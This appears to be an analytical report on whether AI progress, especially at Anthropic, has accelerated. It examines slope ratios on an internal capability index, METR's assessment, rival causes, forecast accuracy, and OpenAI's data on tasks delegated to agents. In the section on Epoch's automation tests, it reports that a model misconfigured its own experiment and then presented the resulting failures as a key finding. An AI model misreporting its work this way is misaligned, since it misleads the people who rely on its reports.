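Anthropic introduced such a ratio in April 2026, in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The company found a ratio between 1.86 and 4.3 on the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's index. A reader could take this to mean that a fitted line became steeper, that the models' capabilities grew faster, or that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Each claim needs different evidence. Anthropic accepted that the line had become steeper but denied that AI assistance had caused it.

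### What went into the AECI

Anthropic fitted its own results together with Epoch AI's public data. The combined data covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and evaluations linked the two sources, so the company warned against comparing AECI scores with public ECI scores. This affects a trend in Anthropic's own models less, because they were tested on many of the same internal benchmarks.

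The choice of benchmarks matters more for that trend, and Anthropic called it the greatest uncertainty. The company used the capability benchmarks that its staff regularly track, and acknowledged that this is a selection effect. Another reasonable collection could have given more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for the new model, so its score depended heavily on a few hard ones and had a wide error bar.

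To draw the trend, Anthropic took each model's best configuration and left out any model that didn't set a new high. It then fitted two straight lines, with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The chart gives these slopes for the two latest breakpoints:

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio | Later models on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
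| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 | 1 |

A mistake in the scale affects these slopes but not their ratio. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* points out that Anthropic set the October update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, when it should have used the original June 2024 release, as Epoch AI does. On the corrected scale, the update scores 133. If GPT-5 was the other fixed point, at 150, the mistake stretched a gap of 17 points to 20 and made every slope about 18% too steep. Anthropic corrected it in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, where the earlier slope is 13.6 points a year.

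### A ratio that rests on one model

With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line is fitted only to Mythos Preview's score, so it passes exactly through that score and leaves no scatter for estimating the error. Moving the break back to Opus 4.5 cuts the ratio by more than half, because it spreads the same unusual score over four and a half months instead of two.

Anthropic published the index as a chart, without a table of scores or a confidence interval for the ratio, but we can estimate a rough interval. The Opus 4.7 card puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line through the eight earlier record-setting models. Suppose the first of those eight models dates from March 2024, the models up to Opus 4.5 are evenly spaced in time, the older scores have independent errors of one point, and the two fitted lines meet at the break. The 95% interval for the ratio then depends mainly on the error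 in Mythos Preview's score.

| Standard error of Mythos Preview's score | Ratio with break at Opus 4.5 | Ratio with break at Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.5 to 2.6 | 2.4 to 4.7 |
| 2 points | 1.2 to 2.9 | 1.7 to 5.4 |
| 3 points | 0.9 to 3.2 | 0.8 to 6.3 |

The central estimates under these assumptions are 2.1 and 3.6, fairly close to Anthropic's 1.86 and 4.3. An error of three points would make either ratio compatible with no acceleration.

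Anthropic's error bars are probably too short. The company drew a random 80% of the benchmarks 100 times, refitted the index each time and plotted the middle 95% of the results. Any two draws share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary too little. For a simple average of independent benchmarks, drawing a share f without replacement gives a spread of √((1 − f)/f) times the true standard error, which is one half when f is 80%. Unless Anthropic rescaled its error bars, they should be about twice as long.

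Choosing a breakpoint after seeing the data also makes a false acceleration more likely. Suppose progress is perfectly steady, a new model appears two months after the last one, and its score has an error of two points. A break placed at the previous model will show a ratio of 2 or more about 14% of the time. A laboratory that repeats the test after each of six releases would have about a 60% chance of finding at least one such false acceleration, assuming the tests are independent. Anthropic refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break when it appeared.

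The April data suggest that Mythos Preview was very probably ahead of the old trend. With an error of two points, a score 5.8 points above a steady trend would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But one model can't show whether later models will improve faster or whether scores have made a single jump, and Anthropic wrote that it did not know if the new trend would continue.

*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* drew a similar conclusion at the time. It gave a fluke or an unusually large training run as the most plausible explanations, and proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend.

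### The models that followed

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored only about 1.0 point above the historical trend, which Anthropic considered within the trend's error bars. This is weaker evidence against a break than it looks, because Opus 4.7 belongs to a different line of models and came too soon to benefit much from Mythos Preview. It also had no effect on the slope ratio, because it scored below Mythos Preview and Anthropic's rule leaves such models out. Under that rule, a disappointing release can affect the slope only by delaying the next point.

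METR charted the AECI scores of several later models in November, and Anthropic published newer scores in a December post. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, cited them while discussing whether laboratories should limit the speed of development by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the December post's scores for older models, and *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) gives the newest two. The table compares the scores with a line that starts at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score and rises 13.6 points a year. For the two April models, it uses the distances given in the Opus 4.7 card.

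| Model | Date | AECI | Distance from the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (the October update) | October 2024 | 133 | −1.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 140 | +0.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | | +5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | | +1.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 179.4 | +17 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 186.3 | +24 |

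Scores kept rising faster than the old trend after Mythos Preview. If that model had been a single jump and the old pace had then resumed, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 168. It actually scored 11 points higher, a level the old trend would not have reached until early 2028. The internal model is even further ahead. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports two other unreleased models, from August and September.

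From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, the AECI rose at about 33 points a year, 2.4 times the old slope. If each score has an error of two points, the interval for that ratio is about 1.7 to 3.2. Differences between versions of the index add some error. A commenter on Lifland's post notes that Mythos 5.2 has a score of 177.12 in its own system card, and suggests that the December post may weight the benchmarks differently.

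The evidence improved mainly because more time passed, which helped more than any reanalysis of the April data could have. Eight models spread evenly over a year, each with an error of two points, would narrow the interval around a ratio of 1.9 to roughly 1.6–2.2.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published a much more thorough assessment on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team at the company between August 12 and October 29, whose combined hours matched those of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

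METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3. On the AECI alone, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method matters about as much as chance error.

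Data from unreleased models strengthened the case that progress has sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was one jump at Mythos Preview and no other change. With the internal models included, that argument no longer holds, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

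Adding internal models can also bias the trend, because they exist before the public can use them. The commenter who gave Mythos 5.2's score under Lifland's post puts this gap at two to three months. If analysts date older models by release and the newest by internal completion, the newest models shift left on the chart and the later slope gets steeper. At 29 points a year, a two-month shift equals almost five points. Analysts can avoid this bias by using the same kind of date for every model.

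A one-time jump in scores can also inflate the ratio of the new slope to the old one, even if it doesn't explain the whole increase. Suppose the slope never changes and models appear evenly over the year after October 2025, but every model from April onwards scores 5.8 points higher. Fitting two lines that meet in October would then give a ratio of about 1.5. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) reports a refit of METR's chart, done with Claude, that allowed both a jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope. The ratio fell to 1.63. Starting the acceleration ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview gave 1.69.

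Both descriptions fit past scores fairly well, but they imply different future scores because the jump won't repeat. METR's later slope is about 29 points a year, while dprkay's 1.63 would make it about 25. Over one year, that four-point difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

The public can check only part of METR's work because Anthropic redacted so much. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Even full disclosure might not have settled the matter. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

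METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also disclosed that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. None of this suggests the result is wrong, but it matters when a few people's judgment has to substitute for data.

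The episode also shows that wording can matter a great deal near a threshold. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below 2, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that a value above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Errors of the size seen here make 1.97 indistinguishable from 2.03, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

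### From a steeper line to faster growth in capability

By December, there was good evidence that the AECI slope had changed. It is harder to establish whether capability itself was growing faster, because the index covers only the skills its benchmarks test. If a company trains its models harder on agentic coding, and many of its benchmarks test agentic coding, the slope will steepen even if other skills improve at the old pace.

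The blogger nostalgebraist reports in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that the break in Anthropic's line also appears in Epoch AI's ordinary ECI, an independent index. So the break doesn't come only from Anthropic's private benchmarks. Its size is less certain. A comment on Lifland's post gives Fable 5.2 an ECI of 173, about six points below its AECI. The two scales nominally share an anchor at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the weak link between the public and internal data makes such comparisons rough.

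Tests that differ from the usual training tasks are more informative. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI looked for an earlier acceleration, around the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Three of four measures showed an acceleration, but a single straight line best fitted the fourth, an index built from WeirdML V2. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, too little to detect a modest acceleration reliably. Still, the result suggests that a real acceleration can be confined to the kinds of task that laboratories train for.

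Since December 2025, the compute multiplier on TasteVal, the test of experimental research taste, has been doubling far more quickly, but the final scores have shown no significant change of pace. The claim that capabilities are growing faster would be stronger if both measures had accelerated.

Nobody knows whether equal steps on an index are equal steps in capability, so a company's line could bend because points become easier to gain above a certain level. If that were the whole explanation, every company's line should bend at about the same score. But OpenAI's acceleration started from models near GPT-4o, which has an AECI of 127, while Anthropic's started near 150, and the two were a year or more apart. This suggests that each acceleration came from something that happened at that company.

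METR also found a smaller acceleration for the industry as a whole. With models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4 instead of 1.9. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. In the first case, part of the measured acceleration is spurious. A simpler possibility is that OpenAI had already sped up during the baseline period, which would leave less room for a later increase in the industry's pace.

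### Reinforcement learning, a year late?

The main rival to the idea that AI is speeding up AI research starts from that possibility. nostalgebraist notes that the frontier on Epoch AI's index became about twice as steep in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Broken down by company, the data show that this acceleration was at OpenAI, whose models dominated the frontier at the time. Anthropic's line showed no break in 2024, but its slope suddenly doubled in late 2025. That break was about the same size and shape as OpenAI's, with a roughly straight line on either side.

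Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. If large-scale reinforcement learning could double OpenAI's pace without them, it might have done the same at Anthropic a year later. Each company sped up once, so the frontier is not moving at four times its original speed. Anthropic's speedup happened to come when good coding agents were available.

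Scores from Anthropic's December post make this plausible. oaoage lists GPT-4o at 127, o1 at 142.5 and o3 at 149, even though the three had almost the same pretraining loss, which doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. The scores rose by about 24 points a year between GPT-4o's release in May 2024 and o3's in April 2025. Later training methods can therefore produce a slope nearly as steep as Anthropic's recent one.

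The timing makes this explanation harder to accept. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025, yet it scored less than a point above the old trend. The rival account holds only if Anthropic expanded reinforcement learning to a large scale later in the year. That may be true, but to confirm it, outsiders would need to know how much the company spent on each stage of training.

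METR saw data of this kind and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This finding appears to concern growth in total compute, which could continue at the usual rate even if a company shifted compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has also said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations each. This makes enormous training runs a less likely explanation for the year as a whole, although Mythos Preview may have been an exception.

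The two accounts make different predictions. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, expected progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow faster than the rest. If AI assistance is the main cause, the line should instead keep getting steeper as the assisting models improve. So far the AECI shows roughly a straight line at twice the old slope, which doesn't clearly favour either account.

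If strong coding agents caused the break in Anthropic's trend, OpenAI's trend line should bend a second time, because its researchers also had such agents in 2026. That second bend would be hard to explain by late adoption of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI had moved to reasoning models well before.

### What would show that AI assistance was the cause

In April, Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI assistance had not doubled its pace. Its staff had interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they attributed those gains to human research done without significant help from the models of the time. The company called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public. Mythos Preview's score could reflect help only from earlier models, because Mythos Preview had not yet contributed to a successor. When staff followed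 up early reports that it had made major discoveries, its contributions turned out to be smaller than reported. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an idea that a person had specified.

The remaining reason was an estimate of how much a rise in productivity speeds up progress. In a survey, technical staff estimated that they were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as they would be without AI (geometric mean). Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Productivity would have to rise by about ten times as much to double the pace.

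If multiplying researchers' productivity by u multiplies the pace of progress by uᵉ, the disagreement is about the size of e. The exponent is below one because computing power limits what extra labour can achieve. Anthropic's figures imply that a 40-fold productivity gain would double the pace of progress, which puts e at about 0.19. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* assumed that a 1.6-fold gain would multiply the pace by 1.2, which puts e at about 0.39.

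| Exponent | Pace of progress with fourfold productivity | Productivity gain needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 (Anthropic, April) | 1.3 times | 40 times |
| 0.39 (*Are the last 3 months…*) | 1.7 times | 6 times |

The input to the formula is also disputed. The same essay estimates that the true gain was closer to 1.6 times than four, partly because METR found in an earlier study that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI systems are as useful as making its staff four times as fast at everything.

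Records of finished work avoid some of the problems with surveys. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic models, this implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Kwa assumes that code is no more verbose than before and that each line is worth as much, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the argument. Even if Kwa is right, doubled productivity makes progress only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast with the exponents above.

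By November, METR was guessing that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for a factor of about 1.7. For that, productivity would have to rise about fourfold with the higher exponent and 17-fold with the lower one. METR's guess is therefore compatible with Anthropic's staff survey only if computing power limits research less than Anthropic assumed in April.

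METR called this judgment substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed to the late-2025 acceleration. Reinforcement learning could therefore have started the break and AI assistance could have sustained it. Some of the people METR interviewed favoured other explanations. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, so readers know only that it was not AI.

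Hiring, new training methods and AI assistance can all make the line steeper, so we can't tell from a steeper line which of them caused it. Anthropic made the same point in April and proposed using the AECI mainly to rule out a large effect from AI, since AI can't be accelerating progress much if progress hasn't accelerated. This is a sensible use of the index, but it has two limits. First, the ratio has to be precise enough to exclude an acceleration, and an interval from 1.2 to 2.9 is too wide for that. Second, AI assistance might offset growing difficulty elsewhere, so the line could stay straight when progress would have slowed without AI.

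Direct evidence would have to come from the research process. A laboratory could record in advance which projects use AI heavily, then compare how much each project adds to the next model. It could also randomly assign some projects to use older AI tools, though this would slow down a company that is racing its competitors. Failing that, it could publish a dated list of the advances behind each model, with the share of ideas, code and experiments that came from AI. For the break of late 2025, the most important dates are when Anthropic expanded reinforcement learning and when its researchers began to rely on coding agents, and only Anthropic has those dates.

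## Do these trends predict later models and real work?

A forecaster can use a trend line without knowing what caused it, as long as the line keeps predicting new results. Enough time has passed to compare forecasts from 2025 and early 2026 with the models that followed. OpenAI and Google have also begun to publish figures on how well AI agents do work assigned by the companies' own staff.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

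In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress and found that most had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

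Some of the missed forecasts did not involve test items. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but according to Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July.

Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score only 32% on Epoch AI's FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Part of that 62-point miss comes from Epoch's June corrections to the problems, which raised GPT-5.4 Pro's score from 50% to 82%. If the corrections raised other scores in the same proportion, 94% corresponds to about 57% on the version that existed when Todd made the forecast. That would still be a large miss, at 25 points, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on the original problems also beat the forecast.

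All these forecasts cover the same 18 months, so their errors are closer to one observation than to hundreds. They show that people underestimated AI progress during one fast period, not that people always underestimate it. A forecaster who now corrects for past pessimism is assuming that the next period will be as surprising as the last.

### Extending the line instead

Extrapolating the trend gave better predictions than most people did, though it also underestimated progress. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compares four models (o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) with METR's original trend, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months. Each model was one to three months ahead of that trend, so its horizon was 10% to 35% longer than predicted. Those are small errors for a line fitted to 170 tasks. The four results aren't independent, since the models attempted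 much the same tasks, but none of the results was used to fit the line.

Forecasts from the start of 2026 are a harder test, because METR had published several trends to choose from by then. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3-hour horizon in November 2025 and extends each of the January trends by a year.

| Forecast | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's trend since 2019 (doubling every 197 days) | 19 hours |
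| METR's trend since 2023 (131 days) | 37 hours |
| METR's trend since 2024 (89 days) | 91 hours |
| Cotra's median in January, for the end of 2026 | 24 hours |
| Reported result, November 2026 | about 40 hours |

The middle line came within about 10% of the result, while Cotra's forecast was well below it. This is good evidence for small sets. METR's 228 tasks, only 31 of them longer than eight hours, were enough to predict the next year's progress on tasks of that kind better than an informed person did.

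But nobody knew in January which of the three lines to extend, and they differ by almost a factor of five. METR also added new tasks before measuring the result, and measurements of very long tasks are rough. A fair test has to choose the line in advance. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, does this by fitting METR's trend only to models released before coding agents took off, then comparing the trend's predictions with results from later models. The paper adds that such a check can't validate the future path or show when businesses will change what they buy.

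### What OpenAI's staff hand over

A trend line can predict the next benchmark result very well and still be a poor guide to how models perform in real work. The most detailed evidence on this comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November 18 report on how the company's researchers use coding agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in.

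| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The tasks are whatever researchers asked agents to do, rather than items written for a test, so OpenAI had to work out afterwards how hard each one was and whether it had succeeded. OpenAI's September report, which has the same main title, explains the method. The outcome is judged by an "agentic classifier", an AI system that investigates and labels each case. OpenAI groups the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. It excludes cases whose outcome is uncertain, and its chart leaves out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

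The excluded sessions could distort these results more than sampling error does. Even with only 50 sessions a month, the rise from 23% to 46% would have a standard error of about nine points, and OpenAI probably has far more sessions than that. But suppose 300 of 1,000 sessions are excluded because the classifier can't determine whether they succeeded, and it finds success in 46% of the rest. The true success rate could be anywhere from 32%, if all the excluded sessions failed, to 62%, if they all succeeded. A change in the share of excluded sessions could also distort the trend.

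The unassisted success rate also depends partly on how readily staff step in. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, so the total success rate was more than twice the unassisted rate. An agent that received help might have succeeded without it, since a researcher who is watching may step in just to save ten minutes, which can't happen during a METR test.

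### A changing mix of tasks

The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so better choices about what to delegate could explain some of the improvement. Success rates differ enough between kinds of work for the change in mix to matter. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users.

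The example in the next table assumes that staff delegate only these two kinds of work. The October success rates are OpenAI's, and the other numbers are invented to reproduce the reported totals.

| | Share of tasks, March | Success, March | Share of tasks, October | Success, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring runs | 10% | 60% | 39% | 79% |
| Serving code | 90% | 19% | 61% | 25% |
| All tasks | | 23% | | 46% |

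If staff had delegated the same mix of work in October as in March, the October total would have been only 30%. Agents improved at both kinds of work, but about 16 points of the 23-percentage-point increase came from the shift towards monitoring.

The real share is unknown, and the bias could be in the other direction. OpenAI's September report describes a notable increase in monitoring work, which would raise the average, but also a shift towards higher-level tasks, which would probably lower it. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this bias, because a general move to longer tasks can't affect the success rate within a length band. OpenAI could remove more of it by publishing monthly success rates for each kind of task and weighting every month by the March mix. A fixed test set keeps the mix constant automatically, which is an advantage of the small sets that laboratories write for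 themselves.

### A gap of 33 times, or 177

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length implied by benchmarks. Naam takes the Google data from the company's model card for Gemini 4 Argon and gets the benchmark lengths by converting ECI scores into METR time horizons. Naam thinks the workplace figures discredit the popular charts.

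| Benchmark or forecast | Times OpenAI's internal horizon | Times Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI estimate for the same model | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI estimate for the best model on September 1 | 133 | 177 |

By the benchmark conversion in the last row, the best AI could reliably do work that takes a person 26.7 hours, or about three working days. That estimate implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for the agents in actual use at OpenAI and nine minutes for those at Google.

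OpenAI's two published task-length bands allow a rough check. It assumes the tasks last about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale, and draws the type of curve METR uses through the two success rates.

| Horizon on OpenAI's delegated tasks | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

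The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The check also supports Naam's other main claim, that the internal 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. But the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, not very far from the 3.6 months on METR's own tasks. A reader could therefore use the same four percentages to call progress at OpenAI fast or slow, depending on which horizon they chose.

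The 50% horizon is more reliable than the 80% horizon because 50% is close to the observed success rates, while the 80% horizon requires a long extrapolation to shorter tasks. If the October rate for the longer band had been 33% instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would rise only from 2.2 to 2.3 hours, but the 80% horizon would rise from 16 to 24 minutes. Data on tasks of five to 30 minutes would make the 80% estimate much more precise.

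### Three replies to Naam

Naam's essay lists three replies from critics. One, that the ECI might not be the ideal measure, has considerable force. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about ten times the 80% horizon. At that ratio, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model implies a 50% horizon near 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks, while METR's November tests reportedly gave about one week. If that week is a 50% horizon, like METR's other headline figures, the corresponding 80% horizon is about four hours. The gap then shrinks from 133 times to about 20 for OpenAI, and from 177 to about 26 for Google. Much of the largest ratio therefore comes from the conversion rather than from any difference between tests and work.

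Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Some evidence supports this. Cotra mentions informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. The Rundown AI cites an Anthropic assessment in which Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But "led" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the ratings come partly from Claude, so the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's. The question remains unresolved because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, and Naam calls on the company to publish data like OpenAI's.

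Better models can't explain the whole gap. Naam's ratio for OpenAI falls from 133 to 33 when the benchmark estimate is for the same model OpenAI's staff used, so the difference in models accounts for a factor of about four. To close the remaining gap, Anthropic's staff would have to get far more out of a model than its benchmark scores imply.

The last reply is that a researcher may delegate a task nobody could do as stated, perhaps because a colleague has deleted the data. Test designers try to remove such tasks but don't always succeed. OpenAI, for example, judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks to be broken. If a share q of delegated tasks is impossible and an agent passes a share p of the others, its observed pass rate is (1 − q) × p. When q is above 20%, even a perfect agent never reaches 80%, so its measured 80% horizon is zero. The next table applies this correction to OpenAI's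 October figures.

| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 77 minutes |

If 20% of tasks are impossible, not counting them against the agent makes the 80% horizon 2.7 times as long, which would cut a 33-fold gap to about 12-fold. Impossible tasks would therefore explain only part of the gap. The correction also matters less to an employer, who has to deal with badly specified tasks whether or not they count against the agent.

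### Whose hours?

METR's hours and OpenAI's hours probably describe different people, which may matter as much as any of these other explanations. METR times professionals who are new to each task. In Transformer's critique of METR's chart, Nathan Witkin points to a small comparison in METR's data, where engineers who maintained a piece of software fixed problems in it five to 18 times faster than the people METR hired for timing. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task OpenAI puts at two hours could take one of METR's testers 10 to 36 hours.

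A difference of that size could explain most of a 20-fold gap. The benchmark and the workplace data would then imply roughly the same agent abilities but measure human time differently. METR's line predicted later results on its own tasks well, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the chart "cannot be saved". But Naam and Witkin are right about the practical point, because a manager who reads "40 hours" as a week of an experienced employee's time will be badly disappointed.

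No single factor converts test hours into work hours, either. In a note on the limits of its method, METR reports that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. A gap as large as Naam's can therefore appear between two test sets alone. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, although price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs.

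### Work that calls for judgment

METR calls its tasks "cleaner" than most paid work, and agents do substantially worse when people assess their output as a whole than when a program checks it. Kinniment and colleagues therefore added tasks with no simple check for the November update, including the one in which models designed evaluations and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

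METR's ratings of models' ability to design evaluations did improve, from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. However, a design can apparently meet that bar without being good enough to use.

These results show the direction of change but not its rate, because nobody can say how many points separate "clearly below" from "borderline above". Finding no useful designs is also weak evidence about how rare they are. If 14% of a model's designs were useful, a sample of 20 would still contain none about 5% of the time. On the philosophy task, only people can supply the reference verdicts, so a model that reasoned well but differently could lose marks. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

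Epoch AI's tests of models on its own regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research, show a similar weakness. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the marking criteria on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

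The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, which fill most evaluation sets. The percentage of criteria met could rise for years before staff handed any task to a model, and then they could hand over several quickly. Epoch's staff already partly automate basic chart-making, and Epoch dropped that task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing the task also keeps the average score down, so the score alone would not show the most practical sign of progress.

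### Which conclusions carry over

The direction of progress on a test carries over best to real work. Success on OpenAI's delegated tasks rose in both bands, and newer models did better even on evaluation design. The ranking of models carries over fairly well when their scores are far apart. Two models a few points apart on a test could easily rank in the opposite order at a particular job, since success at OpenAI ranges from 25% to 79% depending on the kind of work.

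The rate of progress carries over to similar tasks, meaning well-specified technical work with checkable results. METR's trend line predicted a year of progress on such tasks, and OpenAI's 50% horizon grew at a broadly similar pace, though the changing mix of tasks makes the OpenAI comparison less certain. There is no comparable evidence for design, planning or choosing research questions, so a doubling time from software tasks is not a reliable guide to progress in those areas.

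We can't infer from these trends when AI will take over a given job. Suppose a company will hand over a type of work once agents can complete, unassisted, 80% of the tasks that take its staff a full day. The next table gives estimates of when that will happen, based on the 80% horizons calculated above.

| Starting horizon (80% success) | Doubling time | Date for eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks: about 4 hours | 3.6 months | March 2027 |
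| OpenAI's tasks: 16 minutes | 3.6 months | Spring 2028 |
| OpenAI's tasks: 16 minutes | 5 months, as for its 50% horizon | Late 2028 |
| OpenAI's tasks: 16 minutes | 19 months, as for its 80% horizon | 2034 |

The last row is the least reliable because it extends a curve through two bands far beyond them. Even without that row, the dates differ by more than a year and a half. Adding items to METR's set would barely narrow that range. The company could narrow it much more by having agents attempt a few dozen of its own tasks every few months, measuring each task by how long its own staff take to complete it.

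## What should a published trend claim contain?

Most forecasters can't run their own tests on a laboratory's models, especially unreleased ones. They depend on what the laboratory publishes, which is often a line on a chart with too little information to assess it. Most of the missing information is routine, such as the date the laboratory last changed its judge, and the laboratory already has it on file.

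### What evaluators publish now

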